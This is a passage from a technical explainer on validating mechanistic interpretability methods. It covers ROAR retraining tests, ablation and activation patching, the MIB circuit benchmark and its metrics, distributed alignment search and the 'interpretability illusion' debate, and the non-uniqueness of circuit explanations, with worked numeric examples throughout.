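ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the one that the attribution method was explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution for image classifiers, concludes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

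When inputs are redundant, removing features and retraining may not distinguish a correct map from an incorrect one. Suppose u and v in our two-number network were input features instead of activations. The output is 2u, so a correct map marks u. If we remove u and retrain, the new network can learn output = 2v and lose no accuracy, so the correct map scores no better than a map that marks v. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features at several levels, so that accuracy drops sharply once every copy is gone, but here the drop would come at the same level for both maps.

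Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data has a similar ambiguity. They generated examples with 16 features, of which only 4 carried any signal about the label, and added a shared noise term to all 16. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for ROAR. But they used a least-squares model, which gives the 12 uninformative features non-zero weights because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the other 4. The trained model's output therefore depends on those 12 features, so the plain deletion test was a reasonable measure of what the model uses, while ROAR measured which features in the data carry signal about the label.

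ROAR also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) took finished attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and using the highest nearby score did so in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results level with GradCAM's.

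The likely reason is that a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't predict the contents of a large hole. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from each image in a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71.0%. When they removed a single random rectangle covering half the image, it was 28.2%. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce such confounding, had the same bias.

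Song and colleagues also give a small example in which maps that carry no information about the model get a better ROAR score than maps that do. The label equals the first of two coin flips. Depending on the model, a map marks either the first flip or the second as important, so deleting the marked flip leaves the label readable half of the time. Replacing every map with one that always marks the first flip makes the maps the same for all models, but it improves their score because deleting the first flip always destroys the label.

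These results weaken the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other maps removed pixels spread more widely over the image, so part of the two methods' lead may come from the shape of the regions they remove. Random patches as large and compact as those regions would be a fairer control than scattered random pixels.

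Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example of a classifier that labels a photograph "goldfish" and keeps that label when it sees only the top-ranked quarter of the image. But adding back one more small patch changes the label to "axolotl", which is a reason to test an explanation at several sizes. They call an explanation stable if adding further features never changes the prediction. Checking this exactly is hard, because with n features and k of them in the explanation there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations to try.

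### Replacing components

Retraining doesn't help test a claim about a component inside the network, because a retrained network has different components. Researchers instead keep the weights fixed and try to choose a replacement activation that the later layers can process normally.

Suppose a component's activation is 11 on prompts where the right answer is "Mary" and 9 on prompts where it is "John", and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. On a "Mary" prompt, the main choices are:

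| Replacement | New activation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | the name information goes, and so does the 10 that all prompts share |
| Mean ablation | 10 | only the name information goes |
| Counterfactual ablation (activation patching) | 9 | the component now indicates "John" |

Zero ablation is the simplest, but later layers may never receive a zero in normal use, the same problem as with blanked-out pixels. Mean and counterfactual ablation keep activations closer to their usual range. They also delete less, since whatever is the same on every prompt stays in place. Causal tracing, a method for locating facts, instead adds random noise to the input and uses the resulting activations.

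The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose two heads have activations a and b, both 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and the output is max(a, b). If we run the original input and patch a to 0, the output stays at 1, so the first head seems irrelevant. If we run the counterfactual input and patch a to 1, the output rises to 1, so the same head seems sufficient. Both results are correct. The first head is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, because the second head can also produce it.

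Researchers can also patch an edge instead of a node. A node is a component, such as an attention head, and patching it changes what every later component receives. An edge connects one component to a later one, so patching it changes only what that later component receives from the earlier one. Edge patching is more precise, but there are many more edges than nodes.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

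Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every edge, which becomes impractical in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v,

where a_u and a′_u are u's activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, a_v is the input to v, and m is a score for the model's output. The gradient ∂m/∂a_v is the rate at which m changes when the input to v changes slightly. The method multiplies this rate by the full size of the change, as though the rate stayed the same all the way.

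That assumption fails when a later part of the network saturates. Let m = min(a, 1), with a = 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one. Exact patching lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But at a = 3 a small change in a doesn't change m, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients, introduced earlier as a method for making heat maps, can fix this by averaging the gradient over points between the two activations. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Applied to edges, the method is usually called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. One version moves between the two inputs in steps and runs the network at each step to get the activations in between. Another interpolates the activations in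 each layer separately, which takes longer.

### Scoring circuits of every size

After a method scores every edge, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, patches everything else and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a standard comparison. Another track covers methods that locate a specific variable in the activations.

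MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit of the right answer to the original input minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual input. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The empty circuit, ∅, is the network with every component patched. If f = 0, the circuit does no better than the empty one, and if f = 1, its m equals the full network's. f can exceed 1 because the patched components may include some that lower m in the full network.

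Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes: to find the parts that help a model do a task, and to find all the parts that affect how it does the task, including harmful ones. They therefore defined two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from none of the edges to all of them, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. For example, suppose a method's circuits give these values:

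| Share of edges in the circuit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each area is the width of an interval times the average of the heights at its two ends. This gives 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.22 + 0.55 = 0.99 for CPR and 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15 for CMD. Circuits that matched the network at every size would have a CPR of 1. The CPR here is close to 1 because the small circuits fall short by a total area of 0.08 and the larger ones overshoot by 0.07, which nearly cancel, whereas CMD adds the two areas.

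CMD therefore can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, as long as both come from the same circuits. Yet MIB reports a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 for exact edge patching on one task. This is possible because Mueller and colleagues build a different set of circuits for each metric. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest scores, which help the right answer most. For CMD they keep the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

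Large circuits also count for much more than small ones. MIB tests circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges, and half of the total width lies between the last two. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges or fewer but matched the network perfectly from 10% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.07. Anyone who wants a circuit small enough to understand or edit should therefore also look at f for the small sizes.

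### Which methods find the better circuits?

MIB's circuit track has four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The other three are two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, in an easy and a hard version. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model, built in the same way as InterpBench, has a known circuit for IOI, so Mueller and colleagues could compute an AUROC for how well a method distinguishes edges in that circuit from edges outside it.

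The negative control is a set of circuits made from random edge scores. On GPT-2 these have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is what we'd get if f stayed at 0 up to half of the edges and reached 1 only for the complete network. A random half of the edges is thus about as useless as none. Some of the other results were:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | AUROC, known circuit |
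|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

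All the methods except the one marked "mean ablation" use counterfactual inputs. The learned mask is a set of on-off weights trained to remove as many edges as possible while preserving the model's output.

EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average on both CPR and CMD, though not on every task. On the hard science questions, its CMD on Llama was 0.22, worse than the 0.18 for plain attribution patching. Methods that select nodes generally had worse CMD scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so each node uses up a large part of the permitted size.

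Exact edge patching computes the effects that attribution patching estimates, so its results are surprising. It was the best of these methods on GPT-2 but far behind on Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Its AUROC of 0.28 there means that it usually ranked edges outside the circuit above edges inside it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They had to use fewer examples because the method is so slow, and it measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second explanation can't fully explain the result, since attribution patching also scores edges one at a time. Because the number of examples differed between methods, the result doesn't show that exact effects are worse than estimated ones.

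Ranking the methods by AUROC against the known circuit also gives a different order from ranking them by CMD. Attribution patching with mean ablation has the second-highest AUROC in the table, but on GPT-2 its CMD is almost ten times that of the counterfactual version. Either the planted circuit is unlike the circuits in ordinary models, or CMD measures something other than whether a method finds the right edges. A method that does well on both metrics is a safer choice than one that does well on only one.

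### Newer entries

Later work has improved on these scores, but no method scores best in every case. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB's private test data. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another recomputed edge scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, because an edge that helps on some samples and hurts on others is an unreliable part of a circuit.

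*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes the combined methods, reports that its best one led the leaderboard on both CMD and CPR. That method has results for only three pairs of model and task, where its CMD scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04. EAP-IG with steps between activations scored 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05 on the same three, so the two methods barely differ on CMD. The combined method's lead in CPR was clearer. On GPT-2 it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the better version of EAP-IG. The method that drops unstable edges had very low CMD scores on most tasks but reached 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where plain attribution patching had 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. They didn't compare running times.

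*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported that RelP, an attribution method that takes gradients through a replacement version of the model, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper took the competing methods' scores from the original MIB paper, so the comparison doesn't show that RelP beats the competition entries.

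A CPR above 2 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote a behaviour, for instance to strengthen or disable it. But they are a poor description of what the model normally does, because they leave out the components that suppress the behaviour.

### The ablation partly defines the task

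MIB's rankings apply to one way of ablating a network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in

- how finely they divided the network;
- whether they patched nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what replacement value they used;
- whether they patched every token position or only some;
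- whether they destroyed the original signal or restored it;
- whether they patched the circuit or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues then varied these choices without changing the circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 in 2023 for the IOI task. The original evaluation used mean ablation on nodes at specific token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Patching edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Replacing the mean with activations from a single other prompt lowered the scores, and so did patching at every token position. The number of prompts used to compute the mean also changed the scores.

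The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Say the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit's average is 1.75 and the model's is 2.05, so the circuit recovers 85%. If we divide first, the circuit recovers 75% on one prompt and 500% on the other, an average of about 288%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they divided first.

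Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual prompts. This matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit to edit a model, because the edited model will answer prompts one at a time.

Testing on a network with a known circuit does not settle which procedure is right, because the type of ablation can change which edges count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues tested two networks compiled by Tracr, including the one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In that network, one edge from the input to the attention head carries only the positions of the tokens. Prompts of the same length have the same positions, so patching the edge with its value from another such prompt changes nothing, and the edge is excluded from the circuit. Zero ablation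 erases the positions and breaks the computation, so under that test the edge is included.

An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and tested three automatic methods that patch from other prompts or approximate doing so. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based versions of the same methods against the circuit that patching requires, all three recovered it perfectly. Even with every weight known, the correct circuit depended on whether researchers counted working out the positions as part of the task.

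The choice of counterfactual input also affects which components appear to matter. For example, one MIB prompt is "The sum of 27 and 64 is". If the counterfactual is "The sum of 47 and 64 is", only a tens digit differs. Components that process only the ones digits have the same activations on both prompts, so patching them does nothing and they appear not to matter. If the counterfactual is "The sum of 24 and 64 is", a ones digit differs and the addition no longer needs a carry, so patching those components can have an effect.

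### What to fix before comparing methods

Before anyone submits a method, a benchmark therefore has to specify the output score, the replacement value, the pairing of original and counterfactual inputs, the token positions, the order of averaging, and how to count a circuit's size. MIB fixes the input pairs and circuit sizes, evaluates with counterfactual ablation, and keeps a private test set so that nobody can tune a method to it.

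Fixing the evaluation procedure makes the comparison fair only to methods designed for it. In MIB, circuits found with counterfactual ablation outperform those found with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the evaluation also uses counterfactual ablation. A benchmark that evaluated with mean ablation might narrow or reverse the gap.

The model must also be able to do the task on the counterfactual inputs, since m compares the right answer to the original input with the right answer to the counterfactual. Qwen-2.5 answers all of MIB's multiple-choice questions correctly when it only has to choose among the options. But when the counterfactual replaces the letters A to D with random letters, its accuracy in free generation is 52%. On those pairs, the model often wouldn't give the right answer to the counterfactual, so patching towards that answer is harder to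 interpret.

The best ablation for someone who plans to change a model is the one closest to the planned change. Deleting an attention head sets its output to zero on every prompt, so zero ablation is the relevant test for that edit, even though it disturbs the later layers. Counterfactual patching shows which heads distinguish one answer from another, but it leaves in place whatever a head contributes to all prompts alike, which deletion would also remove.

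## Could a different explanation pass the same tests?

Deleting or patching a set of attention heads can show that they matter to an output, but it doesn't show what they compute. To find that out, a researcher proposes an algorithm, changes part of the network, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A correct prediction is good evidence for the algorithm only if rival explanations would have predicted a different result.

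### Swapping a single variable

The standard check is an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching to test a prediction. The researcher swaps the value of a variable in the algorithm, swaps the matching activations in the network, and compares the two outputs. *MIB*, the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, has a second track for claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. One hypothesis it tests is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one.

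In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If we work out 17 + 25 but insert the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 3 and the answer becomes 32.

The researcher then runs the network on "17+25=" and replaces the activations that she thinks contain the carry with their values from "30+47=". An answer of 32 supports the hypothesis. If the answer is still 42, the swap made no difference. If it is 77, the swapped activations contained the whole other sum, not just the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

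A swap that did nothing would still be right about 25% of the time on this measure. In half of MIB's pairs, the second sum is random, and about half of those random sums have the same carry as the first sum, so the algorithm predicts no change. In the other half of the pairs, it always predicts a change.

### Learning which directions to swap

The carry may not have coordinates of its own. It could instead lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, and the researcher has to find that direction before she can swap it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

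h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h is the activation on the original input and h′ is the activation on the other one. This changes how far h extends along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

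MIB compares DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to swap. One learns an on-off mask over the activation's ordinary dimensions, another over principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and a third over the features of publicly released SAEs. The crudest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Answer position" is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, and "continent" is the continent of a city in the prompt.

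| What is swapped | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Continent, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Ordinary dimensions | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 33 (45) | 47 (61) |
| SAE features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
| Whole vector | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

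DAS did best on most tasks, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. The masks only select among existing directions. SAE features were usually no better than ordinary dimensions and often worse, although they did slightly better on the continent variable in Gemma.

None of the methods clearly found the carry. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success. They suggest the results differ because Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma reads each digit separately. The models may not carry a one, or they may represent the carry in a non-linear way that no set of directions can capture.

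### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A direction found by a DAS search can score high even if the network doesn't use it in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the swap can work by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and then the output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The value of x is present in h₁, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always zero. So only h₃ passes x on. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5:

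| Direction patched | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fourth row, the direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two original vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ by 4/√2 along v, entirely because of h₁. Moving the first vector by that amount along v adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ has no effect, but the new value of h₂ adds 4 to the output.

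Judged by the output, v is as good as h₃. But if a developer concluded that the network passes x through h₁ and h₂, and deleted both, the output would still be x.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once in the prompt. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which sits between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that MLP and, for comparison, on the residual stream after layer 8, swapping activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

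| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Prompts with the wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

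The first column of results is the average percentage drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A drop above 100% means the model tends to give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that can't affect later computation, like h₁ in the small network. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. The DAS direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, swapping the DAS direction, the direction without its disconnected part, or the whole activation had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every earlier update at that position has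 to pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. DAS can therefore find a direction that changes a network's output even in a layer where the network has learned nothing.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped to develop DAS, defended it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches along the rest. For h₃ in the small network, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine therefore loses 80% of its effect.

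However, this result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this network it removes the loss. With rescaling, v also passes the test, so the test doesn't distinguish it from h₃. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden space can affect it, and h₃ and v both reduce to that direction once we remove their disconnected parts. We therefore can't use this small network to judge whether the test works. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 dimensions can affect the output, so different directions usually leave different remainders.

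Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything, since DAS often reaches much higher accuracies elsewhere. They point out that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when behaviour barely changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference for it. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their own paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal and that three with this effect would reliably change the prediction.

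In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for factual recall, such as one that changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They suggested that these directions explain why edits to a fact can work in layers that don't seem to store it. This experiment is more open to objection because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues object, such a direction supports only the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer" and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, where the test prompts used new names, places and sentence templates.

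Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP contains hardly any information about name position. But they would treat a confirmed case as an interesting fact about the network's latent structure. They think the small network contains two ways of copying x, as in the sum x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the small network's directions can swap roles if the hidden coordinates are rotated, but note that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

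The whole-MLP swap is the best remaining evidence because it doesn't require splitting a direction into parts. It gives the later layers an activation that the MLP actually produces on another prompt, and it doesn't reverse the answer. Two routes inside the MLP could still cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that most MLP layers between communicating components contain such a pair. Unless someone finds such a pair here, the direction in the MLP can control the output but doesn't describe how GPT-2 normally chooses the name.

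### Maps that can fit any algorithm

If the carry is non-linear, the obvious next step is to let the search use curved maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the search can succeed for almost any algorithm and any network. Their map is an invertible function that turns an activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back into an activation. The proof assumes that

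- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation exists that produces each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

The map works roughly like a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input it came from, so the map can assign it the variable value the algorithm would compute for that input. When a swap produces a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, the map can convert it into any activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The information about the algorithm is then in the map rather than the network.

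Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the name task. Their algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. Maps using an eight-layer invertible network reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also fitted, though less well, the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while a linear map came close to that accuracy only at the end.

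The experiments tested the maps on held-out examples, so memorising individual inputs doesn't explain the result. The non-linear map is powerful enough to work out the name order itself, just as the large probes in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks could memorise random tags. But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it. For one algorithm in a simpler task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their largest map was too small.

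Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this problem, but then a low score may only mean that the network represents the variable non-linearly. No principle determines how flexible a map should be. A practical safeguard is to run the same map on a copy of the network with random weights. If a non-linear map found the carry in Llama but did equally well on a random copy, the result would provide no evidence about what Llama had learned.

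### Many explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. Many labelings are possible because XOR can be described in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

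They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy therefore didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where the network implemented it.

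Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, up to about four gates.

These counts overstate the number of serious rival explanations. One of the 85 circuits is the complete network, which contains all the others. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so the behaviour does little to constrain an explanation. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also very small. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so we don't know how many would pass there. The experiments do show that more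 than one explanation can get a perfect score, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest still didn't narrow them down to one.

### Repeating the analysis

Rerunning a method with something changed can also reveal rival explanations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe how Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. That alone could mean the smaller SAE had no room for them. But features of the larger SAE also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one, which makes it hard to treat either SAE's features as the model's own.

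Lee and colleagues report some evidence that SAEs trained on different models share broad concepts, but they cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) for the finding that the finer concepts also depend on the training data.

Changing only the random seed is a cleaner test, because the size and the data stay the same. The researcher trains the SAE twice, matches each feature in one run with the most similar feature in the other, and counts the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. The count depends on the threshold, so she has to report both. Even if a feature appears in both runs, the model may not use it, as with v in the two-number network.

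Circuits vary with the prompts used to find them. A researcher can estimate how much by resampling her prompts and rescoring the edges, as one team did in the 2025 competition based on MIB. Suppose two samples each give a circuit of 100 edges, and the circuits share 60. If both circuits match the network equally well on new prompts, the other 40 edges in each are probably interchangeable. If they match it poorly, the samples were probably too small.

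### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that good scores on tests like these don't justify a causal claim unless the researcher also says what has to be true for the claim to follow. They want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the carry, such a list might look like this:

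| Assumption | A way to test it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The carry lies along linear directions | Try a non-linear map, with random weights as a control | A low score doesn't show that there is no carry |
| The swap uses a route that is active in normal runs | Swap the whole component, and remove the disconnected part of the direction | A high score shows control, not use |
| The chosen sums separate the carry from other variables | Add pairs on which rival variables predict different answers | The directions may contain something that merely goes along with the carry |

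Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the claim, and both were critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and a single person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the practice is. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers, but they used only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could have missed assumptions stated in the body of a paper. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

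They take this norm from econometrics, where researchers often have to infer causes from data they couldn't control. Interpretability researchers can intervene on the network directly and measure the effect. Saying only that patching a head changed the output on certain prompts requires few assumptions. It doesn't require assuming that the circuit is complete, which Lin and Liu list among the assumptions of activation patching. Saying what the head represents, or that it is the only mechanism, requires more assumptions.

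Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If all the explanations of a network that pass the tests make the same predictions about the cases a researcher cares about, she can use any of them.

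An edit can take the network outside those cases. In the two-number network, "output = 2u" and "output = u + v" give the same output for every input but different outputs if a developer sets v to zero. Before she edits the weights, she should compare what the explanations that passed the tests predict for that edit. If the predictions differ, she can try the edit first by temporarily changing the activations and see which prediction is right.

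## Do interpretability methods beat simpler ones on useful tasks?

Benchmarks such as MIB mostly rank interpretability methods against one another. The top-ranked method may still do worse than a plain probe, a keyword search or a direct question to the model. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests or find a fault can use these simpler methods, so they need to know whether an interpretability method would do better.

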